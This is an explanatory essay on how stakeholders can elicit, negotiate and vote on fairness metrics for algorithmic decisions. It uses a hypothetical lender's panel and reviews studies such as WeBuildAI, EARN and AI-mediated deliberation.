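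Even people who understand a metric can mean different things when they agree that a fair model should satisfy it. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewers asked 12 participants whether a fair model should satisfy each of three conditions for each of five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race. Participants supported equalised odds in 67% of their answers, demographic parity in 43%, and hiding the characteristic from the model in 42%. But some thought the question was whether equal rates were enough to make the model fair, while others thought it was whether equal rates were necessary. A third group objected to forcing the rates to be equal, but might have accepted rates that were equal without being forced.

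The lender can avoid this confusion by asking three separate questions. Would you like approval rates to be equal? Would unequal rates make the model unfair? Should the lender change its decisions to make the rates equal?

### Choosing between models

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find which fairness metric people prefer without asking them to pick one. Each test showed ten imaginary people, with their race and gender, what happened to them, and what two algorithms had predicted. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. Both algorithms were equally accurate, so that accuracy wouldn't affect the choice.

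Software used the participant's earlier answers to pick each new test, aiming to best separate the remaining possible metrics. In simulations, this method identified a person's metric in about 20 tests, compared with at least 600 in random order. The experiment included 100 crowdworkers for a model that predicted crime and 100 for one that predicted skin cancer. Demographic parity matched people's choices best in both cases.

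As a simplified example of this kind of inference, suppose the software starts by giving each of four metrics a 25% chance of being the participant's own, and assumes that people answer in line with their metric 80% of the time. If the participant gives an answer that only demographic parity predicts, that metric's probability rises to 57%. After two more such answers, it reaches 96%. But the four probabilities always add up to 100%, so the software will still assign one of the four metrics to a participant whose real reason isn't on the list.

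This may help explain why demographic parity did so well here when nobody chose it in *I think this is fair*. The four metrics that Srivastava and colleagues compared did not include counterfactual fairness, the favourite in the credit study. It is also easier to count approvals in a picture of ten people than to work out error rates. However, the two studies also differed in their participants and systems, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement comes from the method. The lender shouldn't take either result as evidence of what its own applicants want.

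### Judging pairs of cases and single decisions

Participants can compare two people without using statistics. The participants in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions* looked at 14 pairs of made-up child-welfare cases, based on real records, and said whether the model should give one case priority or treat both alike. They all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five treated the children alike.

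Software can turn these answers into instructions for a model, for example that case A must get a higher risk score than case B. WeBuildAI, the food-donation project, also used pairwise comparisons. But an answer about two cases doesn't show how widely it applies. A preference for A might apply to every case that resembles A or only to typical ones.

The participants' reasoning makes this harder. Some filled gaps in the file with an invented story and based their judgement on it. Others counted differences, and one prioritised a case because two facts favoured it and only one favoured the other. Participants struggled to weigh several differences at once, even though the researchers had left out most of the 100 or more facts that a real screening tool uses. Pairs that differ in one fact are easier to judge, but they don't show how people would trade one fact off against another.

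Comparing pairs of cases also reveals little about how participants want groups to be treated. Nearly everyone in the study wanted equal priority for two cases that differed only in the family's race. A member of the lender's panel might likewise want the lender to treat two applicants alike if they differ only in whether they belong to A or B. The lender can't infer from that answer whether approval rates of 50% in A and 38% in B are acceptable, because the two groups' applicants differ in other ways too.

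When participants judge single decisions, they read one file and mark the outcome as fair or unfair. Researchers have used these marks to infer which metric people prefer or to retrain a model. But one interviewee in the child-welfare study called a low-risk prediction unfair simply because she thought it was wrong, without comparing the child with anyone else. The child had only one parent, and the allegation was about that parent's substance abuse.

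Counting these marks can be misleading. The lender's model turns down 10 creditworthy people in A and 6 in B. If a participant marked all 16 decisions as unfair, the model would seem to treat A worse, although it turns down 20% of creditworthy people in each group. In practice, the participant couldn't identify those 16 people, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. Marks on individual decisions are more useful for finding mistakes in the records than for choosing a metric.

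### Writing criteria from scratch

Researchers can also start with people's own ideas of fairness and look for a formula afterwards. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people without AI training said in plain language what fairness meant to them in credit rating. The researchers then explained eight standard metrics as examples and helped each person turn their ideas into criteria a computer could check. Participants could use a standard metric, combine several, or build a new one by choosing whom to compare and under what conditions. When the software couldn't handle an idea, a researcher programmed it during the session. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes.

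The 18 participants wrote 47 criteria:

| Type of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A standard metric | 15 | Unskilled workers with good credit have the same chance of a good rating as other workers with good credit |
| Several standard metrics together | 8 | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the rating, and women and men get good ratings equally often |
| A new test of the results | 6 | Among people with bad credit and short loans, foreign workers have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else |
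| A rule about how the model works | 18 | Credit history counts for more than any other fact, and gender and age count for nothing |

Twelve of the 18 people wrote at least one rule about how the model works. An exercise that offered only standard metrics would have missed all of these rules. Many participants also redefined the groups. One wanted to protect people under 25 and people over 65, although researchers who use this dataset usually protect only those under 25.

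A precise criterion can still fail to do what its author wants. Ten of the 18 criteria about how the model works said that it should not use certain facts, such as gender. Because other facts can reveal gender, a participant who writes "do not use gender" to stop discrimination against women may get a model that meets that criterion and still rejects women unfairly. The researchers let participants see how the model scored on their criteria. The lender should also let them compare the results for each group before and after applying a criterion, so they can revise it if it doesn't work.

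The researchers may also have influenced the criteria. They told participants that the standard metrics were only examples, but participants saw them before writing any formulas, and 23 of the 47 criteria consisted entirely of standard metrics. It is hard to help people express their views mathematically without suggesting what to say, so the lender should keep a record of each person's original words, and that person should confirm that the formula matches those words.

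### Asking hundreds of people

Long individual sessions are practical with a panel of 24 but harder to run with thousands of applicants. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) used a short online survey to ask the public about eight choices in building and testing a hypothetical model that predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They recruited 517 people, mostly through a music-themed science website. The choices included which racial groups' data to use, whether to give the model data on people's race and sex, and whether to use a simple or a more complex model.

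The most popular answers were mostly sensible. About half of those who answered the question about racial groups chose to keep everyone's data, out of 511 possible combinations. The most popular way of testing the model compared every racial group separately, whereas many fairness researchers leave small groups out or combine them. The study's researchers built all 16,352 models that the options allowed, and the most popular model came close to the best available trade-offs between performance and fairness.

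Participants split almost evenly on the question about metrics. They could compare groups by sensitivity, the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies, or by precision, the share of people labelled as insured who are insured. These options correspond roughly to equal opportunity and predictive parity. The split might reflect a real disagreement about values, but participants would also split evenly if they didn't understand the question and picked at random.

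We can't tell from the survey which of the two explanations is right. For each question, fewer than 10% of participants said they didn't understand it, but the survey had no detailed comprehension checks because Simson and colleagues weren't paying participants and wanted to keep it short. People's own reports of understanding are a weak substitute for such checks. In the study by Saha and colleagues, the correlation between participants' confidence and their test scores was only 0.39.

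The wording of a question might matter a lot. For example, the second most popular choice of training data was data only from people who identified as White, and Simson and colleagues suspect that their introduction to the question may have encouraged this. A pilot that asked people why they chose each answer could catch such problems. The survey also let participants say that they didn't understand, decline to answer, or suggest an alternative, and these options are worth copying.

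### Answers that change

People often work out what they think during the exercise. Ten of the 26 participants in *I think this is fair* changed their priorities by the end of their session. A practitioner who had worked on a system for allocating resources told Delgado and colleagues that many stakeholders had very different priorities after a series of pairwise comparisons. For example, someone might begin by thinking only about getting resources nearby, then start to consider poverty and income because other people might care about those factors.

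Some of these changes are a good sign, because people have learned something. But software that gives every answer equal weight will mix a participant's early views with their later ones, and may produce a model of opinions the participant never held at any one time. The lender should give more weight to answers from the end of the exercise and ask people to confirm them.

Earlier questions can also influence later answers. One person in the child-welfare study opposed equal high-risk rates across ages because she had already given priority to younger children when comparing cases. The paper presents this as consistency, which is plausible, but she might have answered differently if the question about rates had come first. The lender could give half of its participants the questions in one order and half in the other. If the answers differ a lot, the lender shouldn't treat either set as participants'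 settled view.

Participants' own interests also influence their answers. The two credit studies avoided this by not assigning participants a good or bad rating. The lender can't do the same with applicants who already know its decision, so it should report the answers of approved and refused applicants separately.

### Preferences limited to the menu

Even stable, well-informed answers can leave out what matters most to people. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, studied how San Francisco assigned children to schools. From 2011, families ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm allocated places to match their preferences as far as possible. The school district hoped this would make access fairer and classrooms more diverse. By 2018, it had voted to redesign the system because many families were unhappy and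 schools were still heavily segregated.

The rankings reflected families' circumstances as well as their wishes. Researching schools took a lot of time, and parents relied on friends for advice. White, well-off parents told the researchers that their peers strongly preferred a small set of schools. Parents without a car or time to drive had fewer realistic choices because there weren't enough school buses. Some African American parents wanted better programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but they couldn't ask for that by ranking existing schools. The schools would have stayed segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

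Robertson and Salehi still consider preferences useful when participants have fairly equal power and resources, but they recommend also asking people about the rules of the system and letting them discuss its goals. A lender that asks only about metrics would never learn that an applicant wants it to count years of rent paid on time, though that change might help more creditworthy people in B than any choice of metric. Every exercise should therefore start with an open question and include "none of these" as an answer. The panel should read those responses before anyone settles the list of options.

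### How one advocate can seem to support two metrics

Suppose an advocate for applicants in group B takes part in two exercises. In one, the lender explains demographic parity and equal opportunity and asks which is more important. The advocate chooses equal opportunity, reasoning that people who can repay should get loans regardless of group.

In the other exercise, the advocate chooses the fairer of two models. The alternative model makes the same decisions as the current one, except that it also approves twelve randomly chosen people in B whom the current model rejects:

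| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Approved in B | 38 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Creditworthy people approved in A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Creditworthy people approved in B | 24 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

The advocate picks the alternative because it gives B more loans, including one more to someone who would repay. But the current model satisfies equal opportunity exactly and the alternative satisfies demographic parity, so software that interpreted the choice using only these two metrics would record a preference for demographic parity.

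The advocate has wanted the same thing throughout, which is for as many creditworthy people in B as possible to get loans. Neither metric measures that. The lender could find this out by offering a third model that rejects twelve more people from A at random, so that each group has 38 approvals. Someone committed to demographic parity should prefer this model to the current one. The advocate probably wouldn't, because it does nothing for B and takes loans away from creditworthy people in A.

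The table also leaves out the number of people in B who get loans they can't repay, which rises from 14 to 25 under the alternative model. An advocate who has seen what default does to families might reject the alternative for that reason. Before recording a preference, the lender should show who gains and who loses under each option and ask for the reason behind the choice.

### Testing understanding before counting answers

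Participants should pass a short test on each metric before the convener counts their opinion of it. The quiz in *Empowering Affected Individuals* came only after people had written their criteria. The average score was an encouraging 89%, but a quiz given that late can't prevent people from choosing something they don't understand.

Good questions ask what a rule would do, because people can memorise a definition without seeing its consequences. For equal opportunity, the lender could display the current model's results and ask:

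1. The model approves 40 of 50 creditworthy people in A and 24 of 30 in B. Does this satisfy the rule? (Yes. Both are 80%.)
2. It approves 50 people in A and 38 in B altogether. Does this break the rule? (No.)
3. Can a model satisfy the rule and still reject people who would repay? (Yes.)
4. If the lender approved ten more people in B who would not repay, would that break the rule? (No, though it would break equalised odds.)

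Organizers should instruct people to answer according to the rule even if they dislike it, so that critics don't fail for disagreeing. The test also needs enough questions to catch guessing. With eight yes-or-no questions, someone guessing has a 3.5% chance of passing if the pass mark is seven and a 14% chance if it is six.

The convener shouldn't simply discard the answers of people who fail the comprehension questions. More educated people tend to understand these rules better, so discarding those answers would exclude some of the people the system is most likely to affect. Participants who fail should get a different explanation, perhaps with examples from their own lives, and then a new set of questions. In a large survey, the lender can report results both for everyone and for only those who passed. If these results differ a lot, the lender should improve the explanation and run the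 survey again.

The mandate gives every panel member a vote, and members must not lose it for failing a test. If any do fail, the panel should postpone its decision until they have had the help they need. Managers and loan officers should take the same test, since they may know the lender's business well without knowing what equalised odds requires. The panel's own statistician should write and mark the test, because the lender could otherwise use a difficult one to discredit its critics.

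## Reaching agreement by negotiation and by voting

By the time the members of the lender's panel understand the metrics and know what they want, they will probably want different things. Whether they can still agree depends partly on what they count as agreement:

- Unanimity means that every member supports the decision, so a single manager or applicant can block it.
- Absence of objection means that nobody finds the decision unacceptable, even if some members would have preferred another. It is easier to reach than unanimity, but a member who is afraid of the lender may stay silent and appear content.
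- A majority means more than half of the votes, or a larger share such as two-thirds. No single member can block a decision, but the same people may lose every time.
- A decision with recorded dissent is one that members take by vote and publish with the losing side's reasons. The dissenters still lose, but a later panel can see what they warned about.

Suppose 17 of the 24 members support equal opportunity, four prefer demographic parity but would accept equal opportunity, and three find equal opportunity unacceptable. The proposal passes under the mandate's two-thirds rule but would fail under a rule requiring unanimity or the absence of objections. A lender that announces a "consensus" should therefore say which of these rules it means. For a panel with conflicting interests, a two-thirds vote with recorded dissent seems the safest choice, because unanimity would give every manager a veto.

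### Three teams choose a metric

Luo and colleagues tested whether people without AI training could unanimously agree on a metric. Their process, EARN, has four steps: explain the metrics, ask each person what they prefer, review the metrics as a team, and negotiate a joint choice. They recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 through social media and gave each a £20 voucher. The model rated people's credit as good or bad, using the same German data as *I think this is fair*.

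Each person first spent an hour alone with a researcher and a program that explained eight metrics with charts and individual cases. They ranked their three favourites and set their tolerances. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness, five consistency, one equal opportunity, one equalised odds and none demographic parity. The counts add up to 20 because two people had joint favourites.

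People who favoured conditional statistical parity thought it fair to compare applicants with similar jobs, savings or credit histories. One participant objected that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing people with the same history could hide unfairness to the young. People who favoured counterfactual fairness wanted a guarantee that age, gender or foreign-worker status would not affect anyone's rating.

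On average, participants would accept a gap of 9.3 percentage points between groups such as women and men, though individual answers ranged from 0 to 30. They allowed an average of 13 points for smaller groups such as young women, partly because they thought comparing groups on several characteristics at once called for more leeway. Both averages are looser than those in *I think this is fair*, which had different participants and asked the question differently.

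The researchers then formed three teams of six, spreading people with similar preferences across the teams so that each would have something to negotiate. One person missed the session. Each team had to find a result that all its members approved, without the researchers' help.

The first team decided mostly by voting. A majority chose to compare smaller groups, and the team then dropped the least popular metrics until only conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness remained. Members split three to three between these two. One objected that under group metrics, two people with the same income and credit score could get different answers because one belonged to a favoured group. Another replied that only a selfish person would look at individual fairness alone. The team settled on conditional statistical parity for the model, with counterfactual fairness as a second check when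 somebody complained.

Members of the second team took turns presenting and justifying their three favourites, but nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because they would accept only a unanimous result. One member then suggested using conditional statistical parity first and an individual metric afterwards. All but one wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual metric, and the other member wanted consistency as well, so the team included all three metrics.

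The third team held a debate led by two members, while others said much less. The advocate of counterfactual fairness argued that the lender should remove bias first and consider jobs and other qualifications afterwards. The team accepted this and chose the same two metrics as the first team, but in the opposite order.

All three teams finished without help, which is encouraging, but they were unlikely to fail. Everyone was in the position of a loan applicant, no bank staff took part, and no team had to say how many loans or how much profit it would give up. The similar results also aren't three independent confirmations, because the researchers had given each team a similar mix of views.

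Discussion seemed to affect the outcome. Luo and colleagues calculated the result of simply giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Yet every team adopted counterfactual fairness and only one adopted consistency. A member of the first team argued against consistency because it would require explaining what counts as a "neighbour", a drawback this member had not fully seen when working alone.

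### Combining metrics can postpone the conflict

Luo and colleagues see these combinations as a more inclusive definition of fairness, though they acknowledge that metrics can conflict. This could happen to the hypothetical lender. Suppose 40 applicants in each group have steady jobs, and the model approves 30 of them in A and 26 in B. Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates, so the lender lowers the threshold for B and approves four more people.

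The lender would have refused each of those four if they had been in A with an identical file. Four rejected applicants from A, with the same scores, then complain. The lender applies the second check, finds that they would have got loans as members of B, and approves them. The rates are now 34 in A and 30 in B, which restores the original gap of four. A complaints officer now has to settle the same dispute that divided the first team.

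The combination may have looked easier to the teams because of their model. One participant noticed that changing a person's recorded characteristics hardly affected the ratings, although results clearly differed between age groups. A model like that passes this version of the counterfactual test almost automatically, so adding the test adds no difficulty until somebody changes the model to close the gap between groups.

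Combining fairness metrics can sometimes resolve a conflict. Bell and colleagues found models that kept several metrics within small margins at once, so a panel might satisfy everyone by setting a tolerance for each. The agreement also needs to say which metric takes priority if no model meets them all, because asking for "both group and individual fairness" leaves that choice to the developer. For example, it could require conditional statistical parity within five points and, among the models that achieve this, the one that changes the fewest decisions when group membership changes.

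### One set of ballots, three winners

If negotiation fails, the panel needs a way to combine its members' rankings into one decision. This process is called aggregation. Suppose a smaller panel has 11 voters and three options. P requires equal approval rates, O requires equal error rates, and C requires equal repayment rates among borrowers.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
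|---|---|---|---|
| 5 advocates for applicants | P | O | C |
| 4 bank staff | C | O | P |
| 2 regulators | O | C | P |

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins. In a run-off, everyone chooses between the two options with the most first choices. A Borda count gives each option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, so with three options a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a last choice none. P gets 5 × 2 = 10 points, O gets 5 + 4 + 2 × 2 = 13, and C gets 4 × 2 + 2 = 10.

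| Rule | With the regulators | Without the regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P wins: P 5, C 4, O 2 | P wins: P 5, C 4, O 0 |
| Run-off | C beats P, 6 to 5 | P beats C, 5 to 4 |
| Borda count | O wins: O 13, P 10, C 10 | P wins: P 10, O 9, C 8 |
| Two-thirds majority | No winner | No winner |

With the regulators voting, the same ballots produce three different winners depending on the voting rule. Plurality picks P, although six of the eleven voters rank it last. O is arguably the fairest result, since voters prefer it to P by 6 to 5 and to C by 7 to 4. Nobody ranks O last, so nobody would object to it if each voter objected only to their last choice.

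But the lender's current model already satisfies O. Choosing O would look like a compromise and change nothing, and the advocates might reasonably ask what they had gained by taking part. A ranking doesn't show how much more the advocates want P than O, or whether the bank staff could easily accept P. Members should therefore explain what each result would mean for them before they vote.

Who is on the panel matters as much as the voting rule. There is a good case for excluding regulators, since they will have to enforce the result. But without them P wins the Borda count by one point, and the run-off result also changes. A convener who knows the members' views before deciding who may vote can pick the winner while appearing to follow a sensible principle.

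The list of options can also change the result. Suppose the advocates add a fourth option, requiring equal approval rates every month instead of every year. Monthly figures fluctuate, so everyone ranks this option just below P. A first choice now earns three points. P gets 21 points, O 19, C 16 and the new option 10. P wins because the extra option pushes O and C further down the advocates' ballots, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three.

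Before anyone reveals a ranking, the panel should therefore settle who votes, which rule applies and when the list of options closes. It should merge near-duplicate options and publish the full rankings by group, so that outsiders can check whether a different rule would have changed the winner. Under the mandate's two-thirds rule, a decision would need eight of these 11 votes. O gets only seven against C, so the choice would go to the arbitrator, who would still know that a majority prefers O to either alternative.

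### Models that vote on people's behalf

A panel can vote on a single rule but can't meet for every decision a system makes. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), built a model of each participant's views and used the models to cast votes. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers chose which organisation should get each donation, and volunteers drove it there. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, largely because dispatchers were busy and chose whichever organisation was convenient.

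Over a year, 23 participants helped design an algorithm to recommend recipients: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Nearly all the participants were white. The people who ate the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally didn't know how the service worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

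In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose who should get a donation. The pairs differed in eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the time since the last donation. Software then learned how much weight each participant gave to each factor:

$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{\top} x$$

Here x lists the factors for one recipient, β is participant i's list of weights, and μ is the recipient's score. For example, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1, a participant might give poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1. A poor, fairly distant recipient with values of 0.5 and 0.4 would score 0.6. A richer, closer recipient with values of 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.3, so the model would rank the poorer one higher.

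In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. In the third, they compared the two models and chose the one that represented them better. Among the 14 people with complete test results, the learned models predicted about 83% of new answers on average and the handwritten ones about 78%. Ten of the 15 who reached this stage chose the learned model. One man chose his handwritten rules even though they were less accurate, because he thought policy should come from principles instead of case-by-case answers. A staff member found that she favoured poorer areas when writing rules but focused on travel time and other practical matters when comparing pairs. How people are asked can therefore change how their models vote.

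For each donation, every model ranked all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Nearly all participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and the average of their suggestions gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member had about five times as much influence as each recipient. The participants agreed to this because the staff knew the whole operation. But recipients depend on the charity for food, which might make them reluctant to claim more power. It would also be harder to defend giving a bank 46% of the votes on its own fairness metric.

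A dispatcher saw the twelve highest-ranked recipients and made the final choice. Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018:

| Measure | Dispatchers' choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality between recipients (0 is complete equality, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
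| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without lengthening journeys. But choosing recipients at random would have reduced inequality further, to 32, so spreading food evenly did not require stakeholders to participate. The stakeholders' models did better than random choice at directing food to poorer areas. Lee and colleagues didn't compare these models with an algorithm that staff or engineers had designed alone, a comparison that would have shown what the voting added.

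The simulation also slightly favoured the algorithm, because the algorithm only had to respect opening hours and types of food, while the dispatchers' record came from real donations that a recipient had to accept and a volunteer had to deliver. Eight of the 23 models belonged to people who left before the session in which participants checked their models, so these people never confirmed that their votes were right.

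The charity now uses a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero, which runs the software for a network of food charities, describes a ranked list called Suggested Nonprofits that grew out of research with Lee. It removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. Its description doesn't mention stakeholder models, group weights or voting. The tool leaves out data on local food insecurity because some areas don't measure it consistently, so one of the needs that participants considered important no longer affects the ranking.

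Dispatchers still make the decisions. Ridge, the organisation's director of partner success, reports that the number of donations to the quarter of sites with the fewest has doubled since the launch. This is promising, but there is no comparison group, and sites with unusually few donations in one period often get more in the next anyway. The research clearly influenced the current tool, but the tool doesn't appear to have kept the participants' votes.

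### Calculating a compromise

Meetings are hard to arrange when stakeholders live far apart or have little time, so some researchers have looked for ways to combine preferences without meeting. In one online study, researchers randomly divided 739 crowdworkers into four stakeholder groups and asked them to rank five models that balanced accuracy and fairness differently. Software then worked out each group's priorities from the rankings. The priorities fitted each group's role, but telling participants about the other three stakeholders didn't change their priorities.

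This suggests that a survey can collect stakeholders' starting positions, but that reading about other people won't bring those positions closer. The participants were also playing roles, and a crowdworker who imagines being a bank manager might follow the description more consistently than a real manager with years of experience and a bonus to protect.

Other researchers calculate the compromise directly. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) models a bank, a loan applicant and a regulator. For each applicant, the system can grant the loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. Each party gives every combination of decision and outcome a value between 0 and 1. The system weights these values by the predicted chances of full, partial or no repayment to get each party's expected value for each decision, then applies a rule to choose one.

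Suppose the expected values for one applicant are as follows:

| Decision | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Sum | Lowest value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Smaller loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

Maximising the sum of the parties' payoffs leads to the full loan, although the bank does badly. The maximin rule selects the option in which the worst-off party does best, which is the smaller loan. Nash bargaining selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If they would all get zero without a deal, this is also the smaller loan. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is meant to give each party the same share of its best possible result. The smaller loan comes closest, giving the bank 83%, the applicant 60% and the regulator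 75%.

The result of Nash bargaining depends on what happens if there is no deal. With no deal, the bank refuses the loan and gets 0.6, which is more than it gets from either kind of loan. It therefore has nothing to gain by bargaining, and it refuses the loan.

Vineis and colleagues tested their method on real loan data. Strategies that ignored the parties' preferences tended to be more accurate, while the compromises generally did better across a wider range of measures, including demographic parity. Better predictions did not clearly change which compromises performed best. The researchers set the parties' preferences themselves and added random noise, rather than collecting preferences from banks, applicants or regulators. These invented values affected the results, since making the parties more self-interested sharpened the conflict between performance and fairness.

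Someone still has to make the value judgements. The method scores each rule on several measures and picks the one with the best weighted total, so whoever sets the weights can influence which rule wins. Adding up the parties' values also assumes that 0.6 for a bank is worth as much as 0.6 for a person who needs a car to get to work. If participants know how the calculation works, they may exaggerate the values they report. Vineis and colleagues estimate how much such distortion could worsen the result, but their main method assumes that everyone answers honestly. A panel could use the calculations to see which options each rule favours and then argue about the reasons.

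Participants might also care about how the system treats other people, which a calculation based only on their own results would miss. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) studies a system that divides goods among people and lets them say how much they dislike inequality. The system then maximises the total of everyone's benefit minus their discomfort at being better or worse off than others. The paper proves that the relative loss in total benefit grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, however many people take part.

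In the worst case, the ratio of what someone would have received under the original objective to what they get under the shared one grows with the number of participants. In a large group, one member could therefore still lose a great deal while the average looks fine. A lender that uses any method that maximises a total should also report the largest individual loss.

### AI mediators

Language models can help with the discussion itself. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a group with different opinions might all support. In Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a team that includes its developers explains how it works:

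1. Each person writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees one or more of the winners.
5. People rank the statements they see and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts new versions, and the group votes again.

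A round took about 15 minutes. In experiments in Britain, people endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The simulated election contributed most to the system's success. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms the system gave minority opinions more than their share. Some people would welcome that as protection for a small group, but participants should know about it.

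Tessler and colleagues acknowledge several problems. The model may predict some people's preferences less accurately, for example if they write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes. The experiments used groups of up to five. With a thousand participants, the system might produce bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether it had invented an opinion. They suggest dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in stages so that people can inspect every step. They have not yet shown that this works. Participants also never talk to one another, which may protect shy people but gives participants little chance to build trust.

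Bland wording is a problem when choosing a fairness metric, even in a small group. Everyone on the lender's panel might endorse "creditworthy people deserve an equal chance", but advocates could take that to mean more loans for B while bank staff took it to mean keeping the current model. The lender could instead use a mediator to draft the reasons for each option and the dissenting statement, and have members correct the text. Members should vote on a formula, a tolerance and a table of who gains and who loses.

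A faster mediator also doesn't save participants much time, because they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) makes this point and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This extends the idea behind WeBuildAI, since the representatives would argue as well as vote. But people often change their minds by taking part, and a representative that changed its position might no longer speak for the person it represented. The lender's members should at least approve any final vote themselves.

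### Whether the losing side accepts the result

Most methods of reaching agreement leave somebody disappointed. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing other people's experiences makes losers' consent more likely.

The researchers recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and giving priority to domestic workers. About half first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, the researchers randomly chose about half of all participants to see a map of the interviewees' predicted positions and listen to clips of people describing relevant experiences. Everyone then saw a simulated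 decision that went against their own vote.

People who saw the map trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. An increase of 0.71 would move an average person above roughly three-quarters of the comparison group. The effect on willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain. The map had no clear effect on people's policy views, so they seem to have become more accepting of the decision without being persuaded that it was right.

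These figures are for people who had not been interviewed. Among those who had, the map increased trust by only about 0.18. The interview made people feel more heard, but Fulay and colleagues suggest it may also have made them more invested and so more disappointed by the result. This matters for the lender because its panel members will have spent six days on the decision instead of 45 minutes.

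In follow-up conversations, several participants wanted to know more about how the decision came about. One asked for a sentence or two explaining why a proposal had failed, and others wanted to revise the proposals. Some who hadn't seen the map suspected the process was rigged. Participants who had heard the clips didn't accept every story as an argument. One dismissed "sob stories" as too weak a basis for a general policy and respected people more when they dealt with the other side's objections.

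The suspicion of rigging was in a sense correct, because Fulay and colleagues had fixed the results in advance and selected the profiles on the map so that average support matched the decision. This was a reasonable way to ensure that every participant lost, but the map therefore increased trust in a decision that participants could not have changed. A convener could use the same technique for participation washing. High trust among the losers is poor evidence that a process was fair unless outsiders can also check the ballots and the voting rule.

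Openness can also reduce trust. One volunteer in WeBuildAI saw that the charity's staff gave less weight than she did to poverty, income and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair because many people had built it, but she trusted the organisation less. The lender should accept that risk and publish how its managers voted, since members who discover a disagreement later will probably trust the lender even less. It should also ask outvoted members separately whether they accept the decision and what would change their minds, because average acceptance across the panel could be high even if all eight refused applicants rejected the result.

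## Writing the agreement into the system and checking that it holds

Suppose the lender's panel chooses equal opportunity and records its decision as "people who would repay should be approved equally often". A developer can't program that sentence because it doesn't specify which applicants count, how the lender will know who would have repaid, or how large a gap breaks the agreement. *Multi-Level Fairness Framework* (Sethia, 2021), a thesis that drew on nine interviews about three models at the Dutch bank ING, identified unclear definitions of fairness as one of three obstacles. The other two were that teams didn't consider fairness and that they struggled to communicate about it.

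A specification settles these points:

| Item | The lender's specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who applies for a personal loan, including people whose applications staff decide by hand |
| Groups | A and B, as applicants describe themselves on a voluntary form |
| Metric | Of the people who would repay, the share who get a loan after any change by staff |
| Meaning of "would repay" | Never more than three months behind in the first two years |
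| Tolerance | Five percentage points in either direction, with the whole 95% confidence interval inside that range |
| Data source | Applications from July 2024 to June 2025, the lender's repayment records and, for people it refused, a credit agency's records of similar loans elsewhere |
| Test date | 1 September 2027, then every September |
| Responsible person | The head of credit, with the panel's statistician running the test |

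The panel should settle everything except the tolerance before the developers start building the model. It sets the tolerance after seeing the first test results, and the developers then adjust or retrain the model to meet it.

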